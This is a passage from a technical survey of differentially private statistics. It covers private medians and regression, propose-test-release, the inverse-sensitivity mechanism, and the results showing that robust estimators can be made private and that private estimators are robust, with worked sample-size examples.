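and no procedure with δ = 0 can do better on every such distribution. The three terms are the costs of sampling, of privacy and of searching the permitted range. For a standard normal distribution with ε = 0.5 and a = 0.01, the privacy term is less than 1 per cent of the sampling term, ignoring constants. Even a range of plus or minus one million adds only about 200 records.

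The procedure of Tzamos and colleagues has no test and never refuses to answer. They first design a private median for typical data sets, where many records lie close to the median. They then use a general result, the Extension Lemma, to extend it to every data set without changing its output on the typical ones, which doubles ε. They also showed how to compute this extension in polynomial time. Their result implies that smooth sensitivity is not optimal for the median, since its loss from privacy grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

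A user of a private median also needs to know how far the noise may have moved it. *Interpreting the Error of Differentially Private Median Queries through Randomization Intervals* (2026) presents a way to publish a narrow interval for this error alongside the median.

### Private regression in 2026

Recent regression methods mostly limit each record's contribution in advance instead of testing for stability afterwards. Private Huber regression, which Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) develop in *Adapting to Noise Tails in Private Linear Regression*, is the closest to Hampel's estimator. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of an extreme outcome. The curator also shrinks extreme explanatory values, then improves the coefficients step by step, adding normal noise to the average gradient at each step.

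This takes about np·ln(nε) operations, or roughly a million for 10,000 records and ten coefficients. It uses no grids, so the added burden of privacy no longer grows exponentially with p. If large errors in the outcome are as rare as in a normal distribution, the estimation error is roughly √(p/n) + p/(nε), ignoring logarithms and the scale of the errors. That nearly matches the known lower bound. If the errors have only a finite variance, the privacy term grows to about √(p/(nε)). The curator must choose the limits on each record's influence, and a poor choice adds either bias or noise.

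When the ranges of the data are public, a curator can add noise directly to the sums that determine the least-squares line. Harini S and Tandon (2026), in *One Release for All*, do this for one explanatory variable, with x and y scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They turn each record into six non-negative numbers that add up to 1, total them over all records and add Lap(1/ε) noise to each total. Simple arithmetic on the noisy totals then gives all the sums needed for the line. The privacy loss is at most ε when one person is added or removed, so it is at most 2ε when one record is replaced with another.

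In simulations with 500 records and ε = 1, Harini S and Tandon's method had a mean squared prediction error of 0.00098, of which random error in the outcomes accounts for about 0.0009. AdaSSP, a widely used method for any number of variables, had an error of 0.0164. With 10,000 records the errors were close, at 0.00090 and 0.00103. Harini S and Tandon left out DP-TheilSen, a private method that uses the median slope between pairs of points and is closely related to Dwork and Lei's short-cut. It had consistently done worse than the method in their earlier *Refined Differentially Private Linear Regression via Extension of a Free Lunch Result* (2026). These comparisons used data without gross errors, so they don't test the advantage a median is meant to have.

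AdaSSP adds noise to the same kind of sums, then adds a term that keeps the solution stable when the explanatory variables nearly duplicate one another. *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (Aryanfard, Henzinger and Rostamkhani, 2026) gives a counterexample to AdaSSP's original accuracy guarantee and proves a corrected guarantee for a slightly modified version. For data of bounded magnitude, the extra squared error due to privacy is at most of order √p/ε, ignoring logarithms and the scale of the data and coefficients. The extra error is smaller when the explanatory variables vary widely in every direction.

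Aryanfard and colleagues also proved the first lower bounds for least squares with each coefficient confined to a fixed interval. With enough records, the extra squared error must be at least of order √p, up to logarithms, when ε = 1 and δ is of order 1/n. When δ = 0, it must be at least of order p/ε. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method with δ = 0 for normally distributed data with uncorrelated explanatory variables of equal variance. The sample it needs grows in proportion to p, while earlier methods of the same type needed samples that grew with p².

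## When any robust estimator can be made private, and the reverse

Dwork and Lei made estimators private one at a time, each with its own noise and proof. At the end of their paper, they wished for a general theorem on when the approach works. General theorems followed in 2022 and 2023, after researchers had extended propose-test-release (PTR) as far as they could.

### Propose-test-release in many dimensions

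Suppose each record is a list of d numbers and the curator wants to publish the average list. Mahalanobis distance measures the error in each direction in units of the data's standard deviation in that direction. The curator could fit the noise added for privacy to this measure by first estimating the covariance matrix Σ privately, but that takes a number of records proportional to d².

*Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions* (Liu, Kong and Oh, 2021) avoids this step with high-dimensional propose-test-release (HPTR), which keeps the three steps of PTR but replaces Laplace noise with the exponential mechanism. The curator assigns a loss D(t) to every possible answer t, then draws an answer with density proportional to exp(−ε·D(t)/(2Δ)), where Δ is the most that changing one record can alter the loss. Better answers have a lower loss, so they are more likely to be drawn.

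The Mahalanobis distance from t to the true mean μ is the largest value, over all directions v, of

(vᵀt − vᵀμ) / √(vᵀΣv).

In their loss, Liu and colleagues replace the mean and variance in each direction with trimmed versions computed from the data. If the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, changing one record shifts this loss by about 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. A loss built on a d-dimensional robust estimate can shift by √d/n.

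The smaller figure holds only for resilient data, in which the mean of any αn or more records lies within ρ/α of the overall mean in every direction. The αn records trimmed from the top therefore have a mean at most ρ/α above the overall mean, so no remaining record lies above that level. The same holds at the bottom, so the remaining records span at most 2ρ/α. This limits the effect of one record, as the distance between cut-off points did in Dwork and Lei's trimmed mean.

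Real data may not be resilient, so the curator still needs a private test. The unsafe data sets are now those on which the release step would violate the definition of privacy. For the test to pass with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noisy count must reach about 58. If it passes, the curator draws an answer from among those whose loss is below a fixed threshold. The test and the release each use ε/2.

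HPTR needs a sample of order d/a² + d/(εa) to estimate the mean to within a, with δ of about e^(−d). It was the first method to match, up to logarithmic factors, the known lower bound for such data when the covariance is unknown. With d = 100, a = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the two terms are 10,000 and 2,000, ignoring constants. Estimating the covariance first would take about a million records. HPTR achieves the same rate for regression, where Dwork and Lei had proved only that their estimator converges.

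However, HPTR is not a practical algorithm, because its test searches over data sets near the actual one and its release step searches over every direction in d dimensions. Liu and colleagues ignored computation time in order to find out how many records privacy requires. Their method also needs a new loss and a new sensitivity bound for each problem, so it is not yet a general theorem about robust estimators.

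### The inverse-sensitivity mechanism

The general theorem uses a loss that exists for any estimator. Let len(t) be the smallest number of records that must change before the estimator returns t. The inverse-sensitivity mechanism publishes t with probability, or density, proportional to

exp(−ε·len(t)/2).

Changing one record changes len(t) by at most 1 for every t, so each weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of the weights. The curator divides each weight by this sum to get the probability of each answer, which therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The mechanism is thus private with δ = 0. It has no test and always returns an answer. PTR uses a similar count only to decide whether to publish, while here the count determines how likely each answer is.

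In a sample of 10,000 standard normal records, moving the median past one more record requires changing about one more record. With ε = 0.5, each record passed reduces the density of the published value by a factor of e^(0.25). Neighbouring records near the median are about 0.00025 apart, so the published value differs from the sample median by about 0.001 on average. The noise in Dwork and Lei's Algorithm M was more than 100 times as large, even though its total privacy parameter was six times as large.

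The curator must still restrict answers to a finite range, but even a range of plus or minus one trillion makes no visible difference. Moving the median beyond all the data takes about 5,000 changes, so values beyond the data get a weight of about e^(−1250).

### From robust to private

Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, proved that this mechanism can make any robust estimator private. Suppose an estimator of d parameters always returns a value within R of the origin. Suppose also that, with probability 1 − β over the sample, it stays within a of the truth however an adversary changes up to a share τ of the records. If

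τ ≥ 2(d·ln(R/a₀ + 1) + ln(1/β)) / (nε),

then the mechanism is private at level ε, and its answer is within 4a of the truth with probability at least 1 − 2β. Here a₀ is a smoothing distance no larger than a. The curator gives t the lowest count of any value within a₀ of it, because some estimators return only isolated values.

The proof compares volumes. Every answer within a₀ of the actual estimate has a count of zero and therefore full weight. Answers with a count above nτ have weights below e^(−εnτ/2), and the region they fill has at most (R/a₀ + 1)^d times the volume of the ball of radius a₀ around the estimate. The condition on τ therefore makes their total probability at most β. Any other answer is within a₀ of a value that the estimator returns after at most nτ changes, and robustness puts that value within a of the truth. This argument in fact gives an error of at most 2a.

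With n = 10,000, ε = 0.5, β = 10⁻⁶, R = 1,000 and a₀ = 0.01, an estimator of one parameter must still work when about 1 per cent of records are bad. That share rises to about 5 per cent for ten parameters and about 47 per cent for 100, which is close to the point at which no estimator can distinguish good records from bad ones.

In low dimensions, the conversion is essentially optimal. For one parameter, Asi and colleagues show that the smallest achievable private error is within a constant factor of the smallest achievable robust error when τ is of order ln(n)/(nε), assuming failure probabilities that shrink like a power of 1/n. Their proof notes that an optimal private estimator is itself robust, so feeding it into the mechanism must give a private estimator that is nearly as good. With d parameters, the two errors can differ by a factor of about d.

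Asi and colleagues also find that general conversions based on PTR or smooth sensitivity have errors larger than those of the inverse-sensitivity mechanism by a factor of about 1/ε. Robustness limits how far many changes together can move an estimate, but one of those changes might cause nearly all of the movement. A curator who knows only that the estimator stays within a distance a of the truth must allow for a single record moving it by 2a, and so needs Laplace noise of scale 2a/ε. The inverse-sensitivity mechanism has an error of order a, which is about a tenth as large at ε = 0.1.

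PTR remains useful when nobody can supply R. Asi and colleagues give a version for δ > 0 that first tests how far the data are from any data set on which a fixed number of changes could move the estimate too much. If the test passes, the curator runs the mechanism but excludes answers with high counts. If β is at least δ, the estimator must then withstand corruption of a share of the data of order (d + ln(1/δ))/(nε), which does not depend on R.

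### From private to robust

The reverse conversion needs no new mechanism. Suppose a private procedure with δ = 0 gives a bad answer with probability β. Changing one record multiplies that probability by at most e^ε, so changing k records raises it to at most e^(kε)·β. With ε = 0.5 and β = 10⁻⁹, the probability stays below 1 per cent for up to 32 changes. The bound holds even if an adversary sees all the data before choosing what to change, as long as the adversary cannot see the procedure's random choices.

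Asi and colleagues credit Dwork and Lei with this converse too, but the STOC paper argues only from robustness to privacy.

Thirty-two records out of 10,000 is 0.32 per cent, while robust estimators are usually designed to withstand a fixed share of bad data, such as 5 or 10 per cent. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, worked out when privacy gives that much protection. With δ = 0, the share withstood is of order ln(1/β)/(εn), so to keep it fixed, β must shrink exponentially with n. To withstand 1,000 changes (10 per cent) in the example, β would have to be about 10⁻²¹⁹.

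Some private procedures achieve such probabilities. To estimate a normal mean with known covariance, the best ones need a sample size in which ln(1/β) is added to d rather than multiplied by it. For a fixed accuracy and ε, they can therefore make β exponentially small with little extra data. The usual way to make a randomised algorithm more reliable is to run it many times, but each run uses more of the privacy budget.

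A positive δ weakens the guarantee, because each changed record can also add δ to the probability of failure. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the example covers 17 changes instead of 32. Protection against a constant share of bad records requires an exponentially small δ as well.

Georgiev and Hopkins used the converse to show that some private problems are hard. If no robust method can solve a problem with a given number of records, no private method with a tiny failure probability β can either. For example, testing whether a d-dimensional normal distribution has the identity as its covariance matrix takes about d records when the data are clean, but about d² when a constant fraction may be corrupt. A private test with a small enough β therefore also needs about d² records.

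The same reasoning applies to computing time. Suppose only s of a mean's d coordinates are nonzero. Slow private algorithms can estimate the mean with about s·ln(d) records. Fast robust algorithms need about s², assuming a version of the planted clique conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network. Fast private algorithms with very small β then face a similar limit.

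Georgiev and Hopkins give two fast private algorithms for this problem. The simpler one needs a sample proportional to s²·ln(1/β), so its privacy protects it only when the share of bad records is at most about a²/s². The other needs a sample of s² + ln(1/β), ignoring other factors, and can withstand a share that does not shrink as s grows, but they proved this only when s is at least d^0.4.

### A fast conversion for normal data

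Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, first released in 2022, found the robust-to-private conversion independently. Their analysis uses the estimator's accuracy at every level of corruption. If a(τ) is its error when a share τ of the records is bad, the private answer is within 2a(τ₀) of the truth when, ignoring a small logarithmic term,

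n ≥ max over τ from τ₀ to 1 of [d·ln(2a(τ)/a(τ₀)) + ln(1/β)] / (τε).

This reduces the number of records needed when the range is wide. Reaching a distant answer requires many changes, so the large volume of distant answers matters only when τ is also large. For a normal mean with d = 100, a = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and R = 1,000, the privacy terms come to about 3,400 records, ignoring constants and the failure probability. The condition that Asi and colleagues use gives about 18,000 records for the same mechanism.

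As written, the mechanism is far too slow, because finding len(t) means searching over altered data sets. Hopkins and colleagues replace this search with a sum-of-squares relaxation. They express the requirements for a good altered data set as polynomial constraints, then relax them into an optimisation over matrices that is solvable in polynomial time. The relaxed count must still change by at most 1 when one record changes. The answers with low counts must also form a convex set, so that the curator can sample from them efficiently.

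For a d-dimensional normal distribution with unknown mean and covariance, this gives a polynomial-time private estimator that needs about

d²/a² + d²/(aε) + ln(1/δ)/ε

records, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here a is the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The d² reflects the number of entries in the covariance matrix. Earlier efficient estimators that were also robust needed about d^3.5, or 10 million records for d = 100 instead of 10,000, before counting the other factors. Some efficient estimators had already reached d² without robustness, but their samples grew faster as δ shrank.

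This speed depends on a suitable sum-of-squares estimator. Asi and colleagues leave open whether some conversion could make every fast robust estimator private while keeping it fast.

Hopkins and colleagues also caution that an optimal robust estimator need not yield an optimal private one through the general theorem. Suppose we want to estimate a normal mean with an error below a in every coordinate. The theorem uses only how far corruption can move the estimate, so it has to allow for answers anywhere in a d-dimensional cube. But corruption can cause a large error in only a few coordinates at once, so the answers within reach fill much less space. A proof that uses this fact reduces one term in the sample size from d/(aε) to d^(2/3)/(aε^(2/3)) + √d/(aε). With d = 10,000, a = 0.01 and ε = 1, the term falls from one million to about 56,000, ignoring logarithms.

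### How close the equivalence is

The two conversions preserve sample sizes only up to constant factors in n, ε and τ, and those factors can matter a great deal. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) study tests that decide which of two known distributions produced a sample. They show that a tiny relative increase in contamination can raise the required sample size by a polynomial factor. A test designed for slightly less contamination than is present can fail completely. However, the sample size required for a private test never jumps this way as ε changes.

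The relation τ ≈ 1/(nε) explains how both can be true. Suppose a robust test needs 1,000 records when contamination is just below 1 per cent, and 100,000 when it is just above. A private test with n records corresponds to a robust test at contamination τ, so a larger sample lowers the contamination that the test must withstand. At ε = 0.01, about 10,000 records bring τ down to 1 per cent, and the robust test then needs only 1,000. As ε falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the private sample size rises smoothly from 1,000 to 100,000.

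Another gap is that the usual robustness guarantee limits the distance from the estimate to the truth, while privacy depends on how far the estimate moves from its value on the original data. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026) study this movement directly in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*. For the median of n normal records, the usual guarantee allows one bad record to move the estimate by about 1/√n, but the median actually moves by at most order 1/n.

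They prove that any estimator of a d-dimensional normal mean with the best possible accuracy must sometimes move by at least order τ + √(τd/n) when a share τ of the data changes. Ignoring constants, this lower bound is about 0.02 when d = 100, n = 10,000 and τ = 0.01, while the usual guarantee limits the movement only to about 0.11. An estimator exists that nearly matches the lower bound, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

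### Where fast algorithms fall behind

That estimator comes from *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, which uses both conversions. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution for an unknown mean and updates it with data. For a normal prior and normal data, the best estimate is the sample mean pulled towards the prior mean. The curator therefore needs the mean of this sample, not of the population. The corresponding robust problem is to recover the sample's mean from before an adversary changed the data.

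In the simplest case, a slow private algorithm has an error of about d/(εn) relative to the best Bayesian estimate, and the fast one adds about d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2)·n^(3/4)). With d = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.5, these two terms are 0.02 and 0.045, ignoring constants and logarithms, and both are below the ordinary sampling error of 0.1.

The slow algorithm searches for a version of the data in which no small group of records has an average far from the overall mean. This is the resilience that Liu and colleagues relied on, and checking it precisely appears to be computationally hard. The evidence is from the low-degree framework, which predicts that a problem is hard if no low-degree polynomial of the data can solve it. The private-to-robust conversion then extends this hardness to private estimation. The matching lower bound applies when β is about e^(−d) and δ = 0, so a fast algorithm that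 fails more often might still do better.

Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, come much closer to closing the gap. Each of n people contributes m observations, such as words typed on a phone, and each observation falls into one of d categories. The aim is to learn how common each category is while protecting everything that a person contributed. Two data sets are neighbours here if they differ in one person's whole batch. With δ = 0, the new algorithm runs in polynomial time and reaches a total variation error of a with about

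d/(a²m) + d/(a√m·ε) + d/ε

people, which is optimal up to logarithms. For 1,000 categories, a = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this comes to about 5,000 people with 100 observations each, or 122,000 with one each, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The algorithm applies the fast conversion of Hopkins and colleagues. It counts how many people's batches the curator must discard before the rest vary as much as chance predicts. Checking this for every set of categories would take 2^d conditions, so Kamath and colleagues use a single condition on a matrix instead.

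The underlying fast robust estimator has an error of about τ·√(ln(1/τ)/m), while the best possible error is about τ/√m. Kamath and colleagues prove that no algorithm using a reasonable number of approximate averages of the data can remove the extra logarithm in general. If this reflects a limit on all fast algorithms, then by the private-to-robust conversion, fast private estimators with a failure probability of about e^(−d) should need about √ln(1/(a√m)) times as many people in the privacy term when a√m is small. For a = 0.001 and m = 100, that factor is only about 2.
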